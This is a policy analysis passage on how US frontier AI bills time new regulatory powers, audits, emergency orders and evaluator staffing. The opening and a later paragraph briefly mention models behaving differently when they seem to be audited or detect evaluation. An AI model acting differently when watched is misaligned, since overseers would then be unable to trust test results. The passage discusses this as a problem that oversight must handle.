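Specialists also disagree about how to test the models themselves. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behaved slightly differently depending on who appeared to be using them, and were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models when the models show no sign of detecting an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen.

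There are probably enough auditors for six companies to sign contracts by 31 December, but not for six thorough examinations of leading models at once. The accord calls for an "external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify how thorough the examination must be, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only checks its paperwork.

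## How should a law time new powers while AI advances quickly?

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would give new duties to an office in the Commerce Department that is very small or doesn't exist yet. Under the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, the government's power to stop a dangerous model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Whether that is too long depends partly on how fast AI improves and partly on which duties have to wait, since an office can collect incident reports long before it can judge whether a model is safe to release.

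### Setting the start date

The simplest tool is a commencement date written into the law. Everyone can plan for it, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff did for 21 July 2011. But the agency may not be ready in time. Lawmakers may then have to postpone the date, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI, or the agency may fall behind, as England's building regulator did.

British laws often let a minister choose when they take effect. Parliament passed an Act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, and no government has brought it into force. Courts can't do much about such delays. In 1995 the Law Lords ruled that the home secretary could not abandon a compensation scheme that Parliament had passed but ministers had never started. He had to keep considering whether to start it, but the court did not order him to start it. An AI regulator whose powers depended on a minister's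 signature could wait years for them without anyone repealing the law.

A readiness trigger replaces the date with a condition. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, companies' duty to hire a licensed auditor starts only after the government has licensed the first one. This avoids ordering companies to hire auditors who don't exist, but a slow or unwilling office could prevent the duty from ever starting. A backstop date or letting someone else decide whether the condition has been met would fix this. The bill already asks the GAO to report every year on the number and capacity of licensed auditors, and Congress could give that report legal effect.

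A law can also use funding as a trigger. A bill to establish CAISI, reproduced by BillSponsor, would require NIST's director to set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations". This condition protects NIST from a duty it can't pay for, but it also lets the committees that write the budget cancel the duty by providing no money.

### Starting gently and stopping on time

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would fine companies. Companies had to start complying, for example by labelling some AI-generated content, and could ask officials for advice before they risked a penalty. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so the government gave up little leverage over large developers by waiting.

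A grace period fails if companies treat it as permission to ignore the law. South Korea's grace period of "at least a year" also lets officials decide when it ends, whereas the AI Act set the date when the EU's year without enforcement ended. South Korea also said it would limit investigations to serious cases during the grace period, which seems a mistake because an office that rarely checks whether companies comply won't learn much before it has to start fining them.

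A pilot duty lets an agency practise before lawmakers decide on permanent rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department start standardised tests of advanced AI systems within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would then use the results to recommend standards, certification and licensing, according to the text on congress.wiki. Testing before legislating makes sense for a technology that lawmakers don't understand well. But Congress wouldn't have to act on the recommendations, and 90 days is very little time to build tests that could support a licensing system.

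Scheduled reviews and expiry dates deal with rules that outlive their usefulness. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials would review the rules on developers' safety plans every year and, every two years, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. They could raise those thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so the law could miss dangerous models it was meant to cover.

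An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a programme, but it also lets a few opponents end it by blocking renewal. In July 2023 the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapsed after one senator blocked a quick extension, and inspectors lost their authority over more than 3,000 sites.

An expiry date can also protect other regulators. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted. The effect of an expiry date therefore depends on who loses if Congress does not act.

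### If the agency is late, does the model ship or wait?

A law that requires a check before release must also specify whether a company can go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. Until 1962 for new drugs and 2016 for new chemicals, American law let companies start selling in that case. Congress then made companies wait for a decision, and both agencies later built up long queues.

Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, models ship automatically if CAISI is late, so only the models it has the capacity to evaluate on time are sure to be evaluated before release. Suppose the law gives the invented agency, which receives 30 models a year, 12 weeks to evaluate each one. With 20 evaluators, 46% of evaluations take longer than that. The law can either let those models ship before their results are ready or make them wait and reach the market late. Under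 either rule, four more evaluators would cut the share of late evaluations to 10%.

The agency needs more people at once if it has less time to evaluate a model. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary government access to certain models 30 days before release, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. An evaluation that takes 24 person-weeks needs about six people to finish in 30 days, or two to finish in 90.

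The default rule also affects who wants the agency to have an adequate budget. A developer that dislikes scrutiny gains from a shortage of evaluators if models ship automatically, but has a reason to ask Congress for more evaluators if models have to wait, much as drug companies accepted fees in return for faster reviews. Congress used this effect deliberately in 1984, when it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned companies from burying any waste that still had no standard by 8 May 1990. The waste industry needed those standards, and the EPA met the final deadline.

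But a strict waiting rule gives the government a way to stop every release by doing nothing. An administration that neglected the agency, or wanted to punish one company, could leave applications unread. A law could reduce this danger by allowing the agency one extension, if it gives written reasons, and then letting the developer release the model to a limited group of users.

Another option is to let the model be released but make its developer pay for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks such liability would give developers' other obligations consequences, but notes that the framework includes it only as a principle, without details. Liability gives a careful developer a reason to wait for the results. It is a weaker deterrent for a company that could not afford to pay for the damage it might cause.

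### What the American proposals would do

Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who tests a model and whether it needs approval. This section includes the July version of FRONTIER because its timetable is the most detailed.

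| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, November revision | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Published safety plans, incident reports and private audits | Private audits, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release, with private audits | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Start dates | Emergency orders at once, rules in 180 days, safety plans in a year, licensed auditors later | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
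| Staff | A new under secretary, with no special hiring powers | A new regulator, size not reported | A new regulator, size not reported | Not reported |
| Money | None authorised, and fees only for registration | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| If the government is late | The model ships | Not reported | The model waits for approval | Not reported |

The empty cells matter because nobody can judge whether a start date is realistic without staff numbers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), SAFE's three sponsors discuss penalties, emergency powers and the states' right to go further, but they give no budget. Their draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced MONITOR a day later.

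The July FRONTIER Act gave its new office a nearly impossible schedule. The office had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, license rules for auditors and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new report. It also had to set up two confidential reporting systems. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take comments. If comments took 60 days and officials spent another month responding to them, about three months would remain to appoint an under secretary, hire staff and write the drafts.

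Some duties in the July bill would work even if the new office started late. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists what a safety plan must cover, so developers would have to publish one after a year even if the office had written no rules. Registration is more difficult because, from the same date, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement in the form the under secretary prescribes. If no form existed, every large developer would be in breach on a strict reading. A court would probably excuse them, but the drafters could avoid the problem by starting the duty 90 days after the form is published.

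Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report no money for its office, so the most serious gap in the July bill may remain.

A delay in federal duties would be more harmful if the law also blocked state rules. The July bill would have immediately stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, while most of the federal duties would have started a year later. The word "new" leaves unclear whether existing state laws would have survived. If they hadn't, developers would have spent that year under fewer rules than before. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because of its limits on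 states. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, could cover part of SAFE's 18 months.

### How an emergency order would run out

The July bill also shows that emergency powers need more staff than they seem to. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order stopping a model before completing a full finding. The clock would then run as follows:

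1. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
2. The Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and reach a decision.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, or seven days after the decision if that is sooner.
4. A final order can replace the provisional one only while it is still in force. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

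If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary takes all 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the office misses that deadline, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. The model can then go back on sale because the government ran out of time, which makes this a less obvious form of automatic release rule.

Gathering the evidence would take much of that time. If the Secretary has published test methods relevant to the danger, officials must apply them before making the finding that a final order requires. This rule might have given CAISI's tests more weight in the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models. Unfortunately, a department that had published no methods would not have to do any technical assessment, which gives officials who want more discretion a reason not to publish.

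The procedure would also be the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans like the one in June. But if the office were too weak to complete the procedure, the government would have no other legal way to restrict a model on those grounds.

### The case that 18 months is too slow

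Hashim and colleagues say SAFE's biggest problem is time. Its 18-month delay begins only when the law passes, so if Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks between the Great American AI Act draft and the first FRONTIER bill as fast for Congress, and that was only the time it took to introduce a shorter bill.

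Developers would release many models during SAFE's 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and GPT-5.6 in the summer, and by 11 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra. That is a new model every two or three months. At the same pace, OpenAI would produce six to nine more over the 18 months.

The models may also change a great deal. In 2025 the non-profit tester METR measured the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. Over 18 months, the slower rate multiplies the length by about six and the faster rate by about 23. Task length is an imperfect measure of danger, but an office that spent 2027 designing tests for that year's models would probably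 find the tests too easy by the end of 2028.

The delay looks much worse under some forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. SAFE would allow CAISI to limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and to require meaningful human oversight of the work. If that power is among the delayed measures and the scenario is roughly right, CAISI would receive it after the change it was meant to control.

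Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups that support early action wrote to the Senate in September that, because of the summer's incidents, the government should set binding standards and require independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared delay on AI with Congress's failure to regulate social media. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since large social media companies had years to build political influence while lawmakers learned about the technology.

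A long delay might make the first months more dangerous, because developers would have an incentive to release models early if models already on sale were exempt from the new standards. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by applying the standards to every model still in use on the start date.

### The case that earlier duties would be empty or harmful

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to do some of the work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this point in explaining why the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests. Testers can find many flaws in a model, but they "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". Starting the testing duty sooner would not supply that knowledge, and a weak official test could give customers false reassurance.

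Hiring also takes time, and eighteen months is not a generous period for staffing SAFE. Britain's AI Security Institute took about three years to build up its technical staff, even with better funding than CAISI has had. SAFE's evaluators would have to work inside several companies at once, so the office would need enough people to replace anyone who left and to move staff before they grew too close to a developer.

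Rushed rules could also last too long. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom repeats the group's warning against freezing rules in place. An office under pressure to publish in 180 days might copy the largest companies' current practices, because those are the easiest to find. Smaller developers would then have to follow methods designed for much larger ones, and everyone would have less reason to invent better tests.

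These objections are convincing for safety standards and release decisions, but much weaker for incident reports, notice of new models and record preservation. The July FRONTIER Act gave its office 180 days to set up a reporting system, and an existing agency with secure computers could probably do it sooner. An 18-month delay for those duties would be hard to justify, whatever one expects from AI. The better criticism of SAFE may therefore be that it delays too many different duties until the same date.

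### Middle courses

Emergency powers can start early because officials should rarely need them. But officials have to learn about a danger before they can respond to it. If SAFE also delayed incident reports and access to models, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on voluntary tests, whistleblowers and the press for 18 months. A duty to report serious incidents should therefore start at the same time as the emergency power, even if only a few analysts read the reports.

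A company also has to be able to obey an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by one Democrat and one Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The companies would do most of the preparation, so this duty could start early at little expense to the government. Someone would still have to check that the switch works, and it couldn't shut down copies of a model that users had already downloaded.

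Congress could also pay for staff before it agrees on their powers, much as Ofcom hired before Britain's online safety law passed. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to fund CAISI's technical work even if other officials do the licensing and enforcement. Even if every current bill failed, the country would still have more people who could test AI models. This looks like the safest of the middle courses, and it is the one Congress controls most directly.

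Early money could become a substitute for powers, as may have happened in Britain. Congress could limit that risk by including dated next steps in the same law and funding the preparation for them immediately.

Borrowed staff can fill some gaps. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the government already has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in cyber, biological and nuclear defence. CAISI could borrow whole teams from the Energy Department's laboratories for a year or two. Loans of that length would avoid the delays that England's building regulator had when it assembled a new team for every application. But the laboratories would lose those people during the loan, and few of the borrowed staff will have tested how an AI agent behaves when it detects that it is being evaluated.

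AI tools could speed up the office's own work by reading company filings, writing test code and searching records of an agent's actions. If they cut the time for an evaluation by a quarter, from 24 person-weeks to 18, the invented agency's 20 evaluators could handle about 44 models a year instead of 33. The average time per model would fall from 16 weeks to less than four. But the same tools help developers, and if the number of new models rose by half, from 30 a year to 45, the backlog would grow without limit again.

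AI tools also create a conflict of interest, because the best ones come from companies the office would oversee. The office could use tools from several developers and run openly available models on its own computers. It should still have people repeat a sample of the work, since two AI systems trained in similar ways may miss the same flaw. Officials would also need to explain the findings in court without relying on a model's answer.

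### Forecasts or views of government?

If everyone expected AI to change little over the next five years, the argument about the 18-month period would mostly disappear, because tests designed in 2027 would still work in 2029 and a late start would expose the public to few new dangers. People would also worry less about the power to limit AI research. These disagreements depend mainly on forecasts, which differ enormously. In contrast to the *AI 2027* scenario, almost 2,800 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey asked about a broader achievement than automated AI research, which explains some of the gap.

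Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to set standards because it doesn't trust companies to write their own rules, while Trump's June order rejects compulsory licensing. The two sides disagree about whether officials would use their powers competently and fairly, and whether Congress would ever grant the powers it postpones. The record of earlier agencies is better evidence on those questions than the speed of AI, though that record is mixed. Ireland's data regulator grew after it received its powers, but the EPA still lacks resources for duties it received in 2016.

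Fast progress doesn't automatically favour early regulation. Schiff thinks it means Congress should act soon, while Freedman sees it as a reason not to rely on fixed rules and prefers private verifiers who can change their methods. They disagree partly about whether a government office could update its tests often enough. Nobody has yet shown that a compulsory system can do this.

The default rule depends on both kinds of judgement. Suppose that holding a model for another month costs its developer and customers $500 million, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if finishing the evaluation has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the disaster. Two lawmakers might both expect 1% of models to contain a flaw that would cause such a disaster, but disagree about how often evaluators would catch it. If the first thinks they would catch it 90% of the time, finishing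 the evaluation has a 0.9% chance of preventing a disaster and the release should wait, whereas if the second thinks they would catch it 10% of the time, the chance is 0.1% and the release should go ahead.
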